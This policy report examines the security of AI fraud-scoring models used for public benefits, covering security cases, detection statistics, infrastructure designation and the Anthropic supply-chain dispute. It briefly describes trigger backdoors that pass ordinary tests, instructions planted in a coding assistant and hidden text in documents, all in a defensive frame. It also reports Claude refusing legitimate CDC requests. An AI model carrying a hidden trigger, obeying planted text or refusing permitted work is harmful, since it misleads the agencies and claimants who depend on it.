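Britain published a voluntary AI cyber security code of practice in 2025. The code and ETSI EN 304 223, the European technical standard developed from it, both cover staff training, threat assessment, supply chains, testing, monitoring and secure disposal. No one has to submit evidence under the code, and no regulator checks compliance.

Central government departments must undergo reviews of their general security. Under GovAssure, a scheme launched in 2023, a department identifies its critical systems and assesses them against the national Cyber Assessment Framework. An independent reviewer then examines the answers, and the findings lead to a plan for improvements. Because the framework concerns whole organisations and their systems, a department could do well in the review without ever trying to get a false claim past its fraud model.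 The transparency records that departments publish, like the one for DWP's advances model, describe what a system does but need not show that it withstands an attack either.

| Rules | Who must comply | Evidence due | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation, logs, impact assessment | The provider, then national authorities |
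| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Test results, impact assessment, monitoring | The agency, which reports waivers to the budget office |
| NIST's control catalogue | Federal agencies | Security plans and assessments of controls | Assessors and inspectors general |
| British AI code | Nobody | None | Nobody |
| GovAssure | British central government | Assessment of critical systems | Independent reviewers |
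| Irish guidelines | Nobody | None, though they suggest many records | Nobody |

Britain and the United States both have independent checks on ordinary computer security, and the EU has the most specific duty on attacks against AI models, but none of the three combines the two for a benefits model.

### Ireland's controls, from design to retirement

NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* is not binding, but it offers public bodies the most practical list. It sets out seven principles across five stages of a system's life, each with questions for the agency to answer. The table gives a selection.

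| Stage | What the agency should establish | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The purpose, the risks, the accountable owner, and security terms for suppliers | A signed decision to proceed |
| Development | The origin and version of every dataset, model and prompt; how someone might attack them | A register of components and logs that nobody can alter |
| Deployment | Criteria for readiness, fixed before testing; results of attack tests; a tested way to switch back | Formal approval against those criteria |
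| Maintenance | Alert levels for unusual queries or results; new tests after every change; plans for incidents | Monitoring records and reviews of incidents |
| Retirement | Removal of models, data, prompts and passwords | A record of what staff deleted, when and by whom |

Agencies can easily neglect the security of retired models. A thief could use a retired fraud model to practise attacks on its replacement if the two share the same patterns. But the agency may still need the old model to answer an appeal about a decision made two years earlier. The guidelines allow either secure archiving or deletion, and for a benefits model, an archive that very few people can open is probably better.

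NCSC-IE works through two hypothetical deployments. In the simpler one, 500 staff use a commercial assistant for drafting. They may not give it case files or personal data, and they should upload only documents they have inspected in full. That last rule is hard to follow because a document can contain text deliberately hidden from readers.

The other department builds a chatbot that handles several hundred thousand public enquiries a year, and a separate version for caseworkers. The public version searches only material cleared for release and runs in its own security zone, so someone who breaks into it can't reach the internal guidance. The software strips suspicious content from new documents before adding them to the document store. Each version has its own tested off switch. These measures address the attacks on document stores and language models in the experiments, and they rely on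 the system's structure rather than on the model refusing bad requests.

Neither scenario involves a model that scores claims. An agency can also truthfully answer yes when asked whether it has completed an attack exercise, even if the attackers succeeded, so the answer doesn't show that its system is secure. The guidelines accept either such an exercise or independent verification, so an agency could meet them with a test that its own staff designed.

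NCSC-IE calls the guidelines advisory and states that following them does not show compliance with any law. It has linked them to CyFun, a general security framework whose certification should be available in Ireland in 2027. In June 2026, its website still listed the full mapping to CyFun and a spreadsheet for tracking evidence as "coming soon".

### AI next to machinery

An error in a water works or power station may be irreversible, whereas a benefits model's wrong answer can usually be corrected with money. In December 2025, America's cybersecurity agency and partners from countries including Australia, Canada, Germany and Britain published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

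Its four principles are that operators should understand how AI can fail, decide whether a particular use justifies the risk, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and safe ways to fail. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They also prefer designs in which industrial equipment sends data out to an AI system, so the AI system doesn't need a permanent connection back in.

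At the time of the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility, one server connected the office network to the industrial equipment. If data could only have flowed out from the equipment, capturing the AI system or the office network would not by itself have given the attacker a route to the pumps.

NESO's solar forecast needs a different defence because it informs decisions about reserve capacity and doesn't operate machinery. An operator can compare it with an older forecast and with the sunshine outside. The joint guidance is advice, and energy regulators decide what companies must prove.

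### A security case for the example scheme

A security case has to show why an agency's security measures are enough, not just list them as a checklist does. The method comes from safety engineering. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to argue in writing, with evidence, that each installation was safe.

For the example scheme, the top claim could read:

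*For the next 12 months, no outsider or single employee can secretly change the scheme's decisions on a large scale, copy claim files in bulk, or stop payments for more than two working days.*

The agency then has to define its terms. It defines "on a large scale" as doubling the number of false claims the model misses, from 2,000 a year to 4,000. For "secretly", it can't guarantee detection, so it accepts a 15% chance that a year of random checks will fail to reveal an attack of that size. The claim also excludes two employees working together, and stating that limit openly allows critics who think it unwise to object.

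Eight narrower claims support the top one. The figures are illustrative.

| Subject | Claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data origin | Every training record comes from a real, traceable case | An auditor traces 200 records to their case files | A changed outcome with no logged reason |
| Access | No employee can change the model or threshold alone | A tester tries with an ordinary and a senior account | Either change succeeds |
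| Attack testing | Few false claims pass within five attempts | Testers attack a copy of the model | Success above a limit fixed in advance |
| Supplier changes | No update goes live untested | Results on the same stored claims before and after | An update that reached claimants first |
| Logging | Staff can reconstruct any decision | An auditor picks 50 old decisions | A missing score, model version or reviewer |
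| Appeals | A person can correct a wrong decision without relying on the score | Outcomes and waiting times | Appeals that repeat the original check |
| Manual fallback | Payments continue without the model | A rehearsal with the model switched off | Payments more than two working days late |
| Recovery | Staff can restore a clean version and find affected claims | A timed exercise using backups | A backup that contains the same tampering |

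The last column does the most to keep the case honest. If no result could disprove a claim, the evidence beside it is decoration.

**Attack testing** needs enough attempts to support a conclusion. Suppose the agency decides beforehand that at most a third of determined fraudsters should get through within five attempts. Its testers, who may change only the details a claimant controls, run 60 series of up to five attempts and succeed in 12, or 20%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 12% and 32%, just within the limit. If they had run only 15 series and succeeded in three, the rate would still be 20%, but the range would be 7% to 45%, so the agency couldn't claim to have met its limit. Even the larger test supports the claim only for attackers about as skilled as the testers.

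Appeals and complaints also provide a warning. The scheme flags about 1,100 claims a week, and chance alone rarely moves that total by more than 65. If someone altered the model so that it flagged 6% of honest claims instead of 5%, there would be about 190 more flags each week. The agency should notice quickly, and so would the claimants. Evasion is much harder to notice. If it kept 2,000 false claims from being flagged over a year, the weekly total would fall by only 38, which is within normal variation.

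**Manual fallback** would add fairly little to fraud losses. During a two-week outage, the scheme would receive about 38,500 claims, including 385 false ones, of which the model would normally flag 308. If staff made the same number of checks on claims chosen at random, they would find about 22. If the agency then paid everyone else, roughly 286 extra false claims would get through, worth about £163,000 if each were the size of an average Universal Credit advance. Holding payments until the model is back would keep about 38,000 honest people waiting. The calculation assumes that fraudsters don't learn of the outage and rush to apply, so the agency should keep simple checks for repeated bank accounts and phone numbers running on a separate system.

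Recovery depends on what the attacker changed. If an insider raised the threshold for review, staff can restore it and rescore every claim from that period to find those that should have gone to a reviewer. If fraudsters evaded an intact model, rescoring will give the same low scores, so staff would need to search for claims linked to known false ones.

### How many random checks are enough?

Of the 942,500 claims the model does not flag, 2,000 are fraudulent, or about 0.21%. If staff check 5,000 unflagged claims at random, they should find about 10.6 fraudulent ones on average. If an attack doubles the missed fraud, they should find about 21.2.

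The results will vary by chance. For rare events like these, the probability of finding exactly *k* false claims when the average is *m* is very close to

*P*(*k*) = *e*⁻ᵐ · *m*ᵏ / *k*!

The agency calculates the false-alarm rate by setting *m* to 10.6 and adding up the probabilities from its alert level upwards. Doing the same with *m* at 21.2 gives the chance of detecting the attack.

| Alert if staff find at least | False alarm when nothing has changed | Chance of detecting a doubling |
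|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12% | 93% |
| 17 | 4% | 85% |
| 18 | 2% | 79% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 63% |

An alert at 17 produces a false alarm about once in 23 years if the agency runs one such test a year. The 15% risk in the security case comes from this. An agency that set the level at 21, the number it expects during an attack, would miss a doubling almost half the time.

To avoid waiting a year, the agency could review the results every quarter, when 1,250 checks should find fewer than three false claims. If false claims doubled, an alert set at six would detect the change in 44% of quarters. It would also give a false alarm in 5% of quarters, or about a one-in-five chance of at least one each year. Matching the table's accuracy every quarter would take 20,000 checks a year, adding 35% to the 57,500 flagged claims staff already check, compared with 9% for the smaller sample.

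Three things can make the test weaker than it looks.

- **The starting rate is uncertain.** An agency that finds 11 false claims in its first 5,000 checks can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 0.11% and 0.39%. The top of that range is nearly as high as the rate during the attack. It needs a larger first sample, or several years of results, before it relies on an alert level of 17.
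- **Reviewers miss good forgeries.** If they recognise only half of the false claims, a similar false-alarm rate leaves a 62% chance of detecting the attack.
- **Small attacks disappear.** A group that adds 200 missed claims a year raises the expected count from 10.6 to 11.7. The chance of an alert goes from 4% to 8%. The agency is much more likely to catch this group by looking for shared addresses and phone numbers.

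An alert should prompt an investigation, not an automatic change to the threshold. Staff can first look for links between the false claims they found, then draw a second sample. Flagging thousands more honest people because of one unlucky sample would do the kind of harm the monitoring is meant to prevent.

### The paperwork objection

Critics of compliance argue that it rewards agencies for writing about security, and they have a strong historical example. In 2006, shortly after contractors and officials completed a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, a fire destroyed one over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". A security case written to justify a model that an agency has already bought could easily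 miss dangers in the same way.

A public body could easily meet the rules described here without being secure. European agencies will judge for themselves whether the security of their benefits models is "appropriate", and many of the Irish questions can be answered with a yes or no. Many of the passwords that auditors cracked at the US Department of the Interior had met the password rules.

Independent checking can find problems that self-assessment misses. The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that GovAssure's reviewers had examined 58 critical government systems and found significant gaps in their defences, though this doesn't show that departments then fixed them. A list of model versions and their dates is also useful, because without one an agency that discovers tampering cannot work out whose claims it affected.

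None of the sources cited here measures whether agencies that meet these requirements suffer fewer successful attacks. Until someone measures this, the objection is a good reason to stop requiring evidence that cannot change a decision. An agency that can afford either a 200-page policy or 60 attempts to fool its model should pay for the attempts.

### Do security controls delay payments?

The second objection is that every check makes someone wait. In the example scheme, 49,500 honest people already face a check because the model flags them. Random monitoring would add about 4,989 people, or 10% more, almost all of whom would have done nothing wrong.

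The agency can pay these claims first and check them afterwards. The scheme would have paid them anyway, so the checks add no delay. They may still worry claimants, who have to find documents and answer questions, so the agency should tell claimants that it selected them at random and that their payments will continue while they reply.

Most of the other controls in the security case affect staff more than claimants. Two people can approve a change to the threshold, or test a supplier's update, without delaying claims. But testing can delay an urgent security fix, and AI-assisted attackers have gained privileged access in under three hours. The agency needs an emergency procedure that lets it install the fix first and complete the tests within days.

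The objection is strongest for controls that have to work before the agency pays. Checking a new bank account after payment is too late if a thief has already emptied it. Flagged advances that DWP later approves take a median of one extra day, which suggests that such checks can be quick, but the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take. An agency could set a deadline after which it pays unless a reviewer has recorded a specific reason not to. For a change of bank details, it could confirm the change through a phone number it already holds, or send that month's payment to the old account if the claimant can still use it.

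## Critical infrastructure status and national security powers

An agency can test its model and rehearse its fallback, but it can't stop a hostile state from attacking its software supplier or decide whose power is restored first after a blackout. Governments have stronger tools for these threats. They can give a service critical infrastructure status, which mostly brings duties and support, or invoke national security, which mostly brings secrecy and exemptions from ordinary rules. Public debate often confuses the two, although they affect claimants very differently.

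### Three separate decisions

| Decision | What it covers | Main effect | Would it cover a benefits-scoring model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designating government services | Services the country can't do without | Security duties and help for the agencies that run them | Perhaps, as part of the payment service |
| Designating the AI industry | AI companies, models, chips and data centres | Coordination and help for suppliers | A supplier's model, yes; an agency's own model, probably not |
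| Classing one system as a national security system | Intelligence, military command, weapons and similar uses | Separate security rules and exemptions | No |

None of these decisions leads automatically to another. For example, the software that balances an electricity grid is part of critical infrastructure but isn't normally a national security system, while a military intelligence database is a national security system even if the public wouldn't notice its absence.

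### Does a benefits model meet the legal tests?

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, recognises 16 sectors that contain such assets, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*. One of them, government services and facilities, includes state and local bodies, and therefore the offices that pay unemployment benefits, but official descriptions of the sector are mostly about buildings.

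A system isn't vital just because it belongs to a critical sector. If the example scheme lost its scoring model for two weeks, it would pay roughly £163,000 in extra false claims, which is a minor loss. People would miss rent and meals if the payment system failed for that long. A national payment system could plausibly meet the US definition of critical infrastructure, but the scoring model by itself almost certainly could not.

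The American wording is also limited because it refers to the "incapacity or destruction" of a system, which, as ordinarily understood, doesn't include a poisoned model that keeps running but flags the wrong people. Britain's definition fits this danger better because it covers the loss or compromise of an asset and mentions the integrity of essential services as well as their availability. Britain lists government as a national infrastructure sector, but ministers don't publish which government systems qualify, so outsiders can't tell whether any benefits system does.

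The NIS2 Directive, the European Union's main law on the cybersecurity of essential services, covers organisations, including central government bodies as each member state defines them and regional bodies if disruption to their services could seriously affect society or the economy. Member states may add local bodies. The directive excludes bodies that work mainly in national security, defence or law enforcement, but a benefits agency that also investigates fraud should stay covered because its main work is paying benefits.

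A covered agency must manage the risks to all the systems it uses to provide its services, including fraud models. After a significant incident, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. A fraud model therefore gets legal protection without a separate decision that the model itself is critical.

A companion directive on critical entities covers disruption of every kind, from floods to sabotage. Member states had until July 2026 to name their critical entities. They had to consider how many people rely on a service and whether those people have an alternative, and both factors would support naming a national benefits agency.

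| Test | Benefit payments | Scoring model by itself |
|---|---|---|
| US statute | Arguable | Very unlikely |
| NIS2 | Covered if a central body makes them | Covered as one of the agency's systems |
| EU critical entities directive | Covered if the state names the agency | No separate test |
| British list | Possible | Unlikely unless it can stop payments on a large scale |
| Infrastructure category of the EU AI Act | No | No |

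### The AI Act's infrastructure category

The last row of the table can cause confusion because a benefits model is high-risk under the AI Act, but not under the Act's "critical infrastructure" category. It is high-risk because it helps decide who gets public money. The critical infrastructure category covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component directly protects people or equipment from physical harm, as a water-pressure monitor does. Even NESO's solar forecast would probably fall outside this category, since it guides purchases of reserve power and doesn't directly protect equipment.

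Claimants have more protection under the benefits category than under the infrastructure category. A public body must assess how a benefits system affects fundamental rights before using it, and anyone who receives an adverse decision based on the system's output can ask for an explanation of its role. The Act exempts infrastructure systems from both duties. It also places benefits systems in a public EU database, while infrastructure systems go into national registers. The exemptions make sense for a valve controller, which makes no decisions about named people. If a government moved benefits models into the infrastructure category without changing the exemptions, claimants would lose rights they are due to gain.

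### The proposal to designate the AI industry

In August 2026, the US non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the President make AI a separate critical infrastructure sector. Its paper *The Invisible Backbone* defines the sector as the organisations, facilities and technologies whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI. These include model developers, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers.

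Its central argument is that a flaw in one model can spread to many services at once, because a handful of companies build the models that everyone else's products run on. These companies also train their models on overlapping data, so different models may make the same mistakes.

Suppose five public services each use an AI model that has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the five models are unrelated, the chance that two or more services are compromised in the same year is about 0.4%. If all five services share one model, the chance that all of them are compromised together is 2%. The average number of compromised services is the same in both cases, but sharing a model makes a year with two or more compromised services five times as likely. The proposal doesn't weigh an advantage of sharing, which is that five agencies with one supplier have only one model to protect and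 might together reduce that 2%.

The proposal's other main argument is that failures can cascade between sectors. AI data centres need electricity and fibre-optic cables, and grid operators and telecoms companies increasingly use AI. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, but a large transformer can take months or years to replace. Even with working generators, a data centre is useless if its cables are cut.

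*The Invisible Backbone* supports its case with some striking incidents. In July 2025, an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of an Amazon coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. The code failed to run only because of a syntax error. In March 2026, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The paper's figures on government dependence are weaker evidence. A survey found that 64% of federal employees used AI at least several times a week, but that doesn't show how many services would stop if the AI failed.

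CISA has a framework of four conditions for a new sector, and Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI meets them all.

| Condition | Argument that AI meets it | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| The assets provide common functions | Models, chips and data centres together provide AI services | Many of them already belong to the IT, communications or energy sectors |
| Disruption would be debilitating | Many vital services use AI | Few sources measure how well those services cope without it |
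| Existing rules don't manage the risks | No regulator covers data poisoning or stolen models across the whole sector | Each sector's regulator could require protection against them |
| Coordination would help | No company can defend against a state by itself | CISA can coordinate companies without a new sector |

The reply in the first row has succeeded before, against a similar case for a space sector. The White House left space out when it renewed the framework in 2024, and officials said that space systems were already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense. The proposal answers that other agencies already regulated much of the space industry, whereas no comparable authority covers AI. That distinction is fair, but it supports giving someone authority over AI more than it supports any particular label.

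### What designation would bring

A designated sector gets a lead agency, a place in the national risk plan, and government intelligence assessments that officials can share with companies. Companies would have to report serious cyber incidents. The lead agency could work with other agencies and the industry on security standards, and identify the most important companies so they get help first.

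CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists incident response, cybersecurity software and real-time threat intelligence as free forms of this help. It also quotes two former officials who expect leading AI companies to be covered eventually but have doubts about how that would be done.

Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead, as he had seen them do over space. He said that every part of government has to agree on the lead agency before the paperwork can go through. He also thought an existing sector, such as IT, could cover the leading AI models. Under a programme called ANCHOR-CI, which began in July 2026, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors.

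Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, said the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. A new sector modeled on them might have an active partnership or little more than a mailing list.

The proposal would help protect only some of the AI used for benefits. The new sector would include a company that supplies a model for a public chatbot, but not an agency that built its own fraud model, as DWP did, because the agency's main purpose is to pay benefits. Designation might make a supplier harder to hack, but it wouldn't help an agency detect whether someone had changed its model's threshold or falsified its training records.

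The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a narrower plan, which would designate only AI data centres as the 17th critical infrastructure sector, set minimum standards for their physical and cyber security, and give CISA more money and staff. The plan does not cover AI models, so it would protect a chatbot against power cuts much better than against a backdoor in its model.

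### Who would do the work?

American officials have been moving away from sector labels. In March 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said agencies shouldn't stick rigidly to the official list of who leads each sector, CyberScoop reported. He later described a shift towards the "crown jewels", the particular systems whose loss would do the most damage, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director, has gone further and called the assignment of sectors almost a handicap, MeriTalk reported.

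This approach could suit benefits quite well. An official identifying the crown jewels would probably choose the system that sends out payments and leave out most of the software around it.

The White House's National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, wants AI built into the protection of critical infrastructure and has urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents operating there, according to Starks's *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (2026). It is less clear who would lead on protecting the AI itself. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a three-way struggle in 2026 between the Commerce Department, intelligence agencies and industry-friendly factions. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that CISA was missing from the public discussion of a new AI task force when the White House promoted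 it that autumn.

CISA has also lost much of its capacity. The administration cut its staff by a third, forced out nearly all of its senior career officials and proposed cutting a further $700 million from its budget, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of these changes. Andersen said in September that the agency had to concentrate its limited resources while it rebuilt its workforce, MeriTalk reported. By early November, his time as acting director was running out and the White House had not named a nominee, according to Starks's *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (2026). DiMolfetta's *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026) describes an October strategy that includes a yearlong schedule for reviewing what the agency can do.

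In ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an interviewee named Krell objected that Washington keeps calling things critical "without building the machinery needed" to protect them. CISA's staffing cuts strengthen the objection. If the agency has to help an extra sector with a third fewer people, the existing sectors, including the one that contains benefits offices, will probably get less help.

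### What the national security label switches off

Critical infrastructure status mostly adds rules. The national security label removes some.

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A model that scores benefit claims stays within the Act even if it sometimes passes a name to an intelligence service, because it also has a civilian purpose. A separate copy that only the intelligence service used could fall outside the Act.

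In the United States, the White House's rules on high-impact AI don't apply to AI that forms part of a national security system. Those rules require testing, impact assessments, human oversight and appeals, some of which separate national security rules may also require. The legal definition of a national security system covers intelligence, military command, weapons and systems critical to military or intelligence missions, except mission-critical systems used for routine administration such as payroll and finance. Scoring benefit claims looks much more like payroll than like military or intelligence work. The main risk of stretching the definition comes from another clause, which covers any system that agencies protect at all times under the procedures for classified information. An agency might classify its whole fraud system and try to claim the exemptions.

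The label also limits disclosure. Britain's Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for national security. A minister can certify that the exemption is needed, and a tribunal can quash the certificate only if the minister lacked reasonable grounds. The public interest test still applies, but the requester is in a much weaker position than Hurfurt was, because the tribunal in his case gave no special weight to DWP's own assessment of the danger.

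Critical infrastructure status can bring some secrecy even without a national security label. A 2002 American law exempts security information from freedom of information requests when infrastructure operators give it to the government voluntarily. Companies would probably share less without this exemption. But an agency shouldn't be able to hide a model's error rate by filing it with a list of software flaws.

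Powers to ban suppliers reach further into civilian government than the exemptions do. In the United States, section 3252 lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives the heads of civilian agencies a similar power over ordinary information technology. A benefits agency could therefore lose a supplier on security grounds even if none of its systems is a national security system. Britain also has a public debarment list for suppliers that ministers consider a threat to national security.

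### Backdoored models

The best reason for such powers is that a buyer may be unable to tell whether a model is safe. In the poisoning experiments, models behaved normally until the trigger appeared in their input, so an agency could run thousands of ordinary tests without seeing anything wrong. An intelligence service might also know that a hostile state had infiltrated a developer, which no test by the buyer would reveal.

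So far, governments have judged models mainly by their country of origin. Australia and Taiwan barred the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government use in early 2025, largely because they worried about where users' data would go. In its July 2025 AI plan, the American government told officials to examine models from rival countries for backdoors and other malicious behaviour.

Banning AI models by country of origin lowers the risk that a foreign government has ordered a developer to plant a backdoor. It does much less to stop strangers from planting malicious text on the public web, because developers in every country train on that text. A ban can also blur the difference between the risk of data leaking abroad and the risk of a backdoor in the model. Running a downloaded model on an agency's own computers, with no outside connection, largely prevents such leaks but does not remove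 a backdoor.

A better policy would limit what a hidden instruction could achieve, whoever made the model. Suppose a model can only suggest which claims to check, and staff also check some claims at random. A backdoor that lowers the risk scores of certain claims will then let some false ones through, but the random checks will catch others. If the same model can also approve claims and change bank details, the agency is relying on the honesty of the supplier and of everyone who contributed to the model's training data.

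### Washington's dispute with Anthropic

The biggest public argument over these powers concerns Anthropic, an American company. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used the company's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

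| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth says military contractors may not do business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic challenges the decisions in two courts |
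| 26 March | A federal judge in California blocks the measures for the time being |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declines to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | The Californian judge rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington appeals court upholds the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

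There were two cases because Hegseth had used two laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dealt with section 3252 and the government-wide ban. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. Judge Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The department's evidence was a four-page memorandum written after the President's announcement. A day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memorandum was still negotiating with Anthropic and told the company they were "very close".

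In April the government had appealed against the earlier temporary order, according to TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026). That order, as quoted by WFMD, only restored the position as of 27 February and left officials free to take any lawful step that had been open to them then. In the August ruling, Lin likewise accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

The Washington court considered the 2018 law, which applies to sabotage or manipulation by "any person". That broader wording may partly explain the different result. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had acted within his powers under the law and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority thought the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in the continued use of Claude, as quoted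 in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Henderson dissented.

As of late November, the full court hadn't decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. For now, the department's exclusion under the 2018 law stands, and Lin has ruled against the ban across the rest of the government.

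### Was Claude a compromised model?

The department warned in a memorandum that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a military operation. The government later backed away from these claims. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. Cloud providers and the department tested each new model before using it, and Anthropic could not see what users typed. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

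These facts rule out one kind of backdoor, a secret way for the supplier to get in. They don't rule out hidden behaviour that someone planted during training, which needs no later access. Nobody produced evidence that Claude had any such behaviour. The government conceded that the same doubt applies to competitors' models, so replacing Claude with one of them would not remove it.

The remaining issue was trust. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said at the May hearing that even a model from a willing supplier might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box". If unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, an official could exclude almost any AI supplier. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens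 what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The CCIA represents technology companies and had supported Anthropic in court, but its concern about how broad the reasoning is seems justified.

The government's side also has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, contends that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of technology a mission depends on. A benefits agency could face a mild version of this problem, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did in 2025 when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and there was no evidence of malice, but a safeguard written for the general public had interfered with a public health agency's work. A fraud team that asks a chatbot about forging payslips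 might have the same trouble.

Public bodies should be careful about relying on Lin's findings on access for reassurance, because the findings concern models on the department's own systems. The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene in real time, and if a service uses a model through another company's cloud, the supplier or the cloud company may determine which version it gets. An agency needs to establish for its own contract who can change the model, who can see the questions and who can switch it off.

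### A supplier gone in a weekend

Federal agencies suddenly lost access to Anthropic's models. On Friday 27 February, the federal personnel office blocked Claude with immediate effect, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a platform that other agencies used. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable its version. The following Monday, it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", work that agencies would ideally do before losing access. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on Tuesday, and Anthropic's models were off the Treasury's systems by the end of the week.

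Two of these departments run very large benefit programmes. The court's account contains no evidence that Claude decided any claims or that anyone missed a payment. But if the departments had used it to sort applications, that work would have stopped because of a dispute about weapons and surveillance, unrelated to benefits.

The timing was also odd, because the President allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of Defense, where the supposed danger was greatest, while civilian offices with far less at stake stopped using the model within days. A phase-out makes sense if a sudden switch would do more harm than continuing to use the model, and that applies to people waiting for benefits as much as to soldiers.

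Public services in other countries also depend on American companies' models, including GOV.UK Chat and Ukraine's Diia.AI. The American ban did not apply to either, but a company in financial or legal trouble at home might change its service abroad, and a foreign agency would have little influence over the outcome.

The usual remedy is a second supplier, provided the agency tests the replacement in advance on the same questions or stored claims and checks that the two products don't run on the same underlying model or cloud. Keeping a second model ready costs money, so a small council might do better to plan for staff to take over. In either case, the contract should require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing a model, although this requirement can't bind a president.

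### The case for the label

Supporters of stronger status for benefits systems can point to money, intelligence and priority in recovery.

Money is the weakest of the three. Designation doesn't come with a budget, and American benefits offices already belong to a recognised sector, so a new label might not bring them any help they can't already request. Its practical value would be political, since a finance ministry may find it harder to refuse to fund an upgrade for something the government has officially called critical.

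Access to intelligence is a better argument for involving national security agencies. A benefits agency can study its own claims, but it can't find out by itself that a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone at its software supplier. The Brennan Center describes a classified process for testing AI that CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency are setting up under a presidential order. A civilian agency could benefit from knowing that a model had failed, even if it never learned how.

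Priority in recovery may matter most to claimants. If an attack disables ten public bodies and there are only enough specialists to help three, someone has to decide which to help first. A benefits payment system could easily rank below a hospital or power station, and perhaps it should on the first day, but the order might need to change by the end of the month, when rent is due. Formal status at least gives the benefits agency a part in discussing that order.

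### The case against it

Critics fear that designating these systems as critical infrastructure would weaken appeals, reduce scrutiny and lead agencies to treat claimants as suspects. Most of these concerns apply to national security powers, and far fewer apply to critical infrastructure status.

A British claimant could still appeal against a decision on her own benefit if the system were designated critical infrastructure. Secrecy is more likely to affect a challenge to the system itself, because the government can ask the High Court to hear sensitive national security evidence in a closed hearing. The claimant and her lawyers can't attend, and the security-cleared advocate who represents her interests normally can't discuss the evidence with her, so she might lose a discrimination case without learning why.

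Supporters would reply that details of an attack need protection and that a judge still sees them. That is reasonable for a live security flaw but much less convincing for fairness results. DWP resisted publishing such results before it released the assessment that exposed the problem with older claimants, and a national security exemption would have given it a stronger reason to refuse.

Another problem with security screening of claimants is that hostile agents among them would be extremely rare. Suppose ten of the example scheme's million claims came from a hostile state, and a screen caught all ten but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other claims. It would flag about 1,000 people who had nothing to do with the attack, or 100 for each attacker. An ordinary fraud flag might delay a payment by a day, but a national security flag might last for years in files that the person can't see,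 and could affect a visa or a job.

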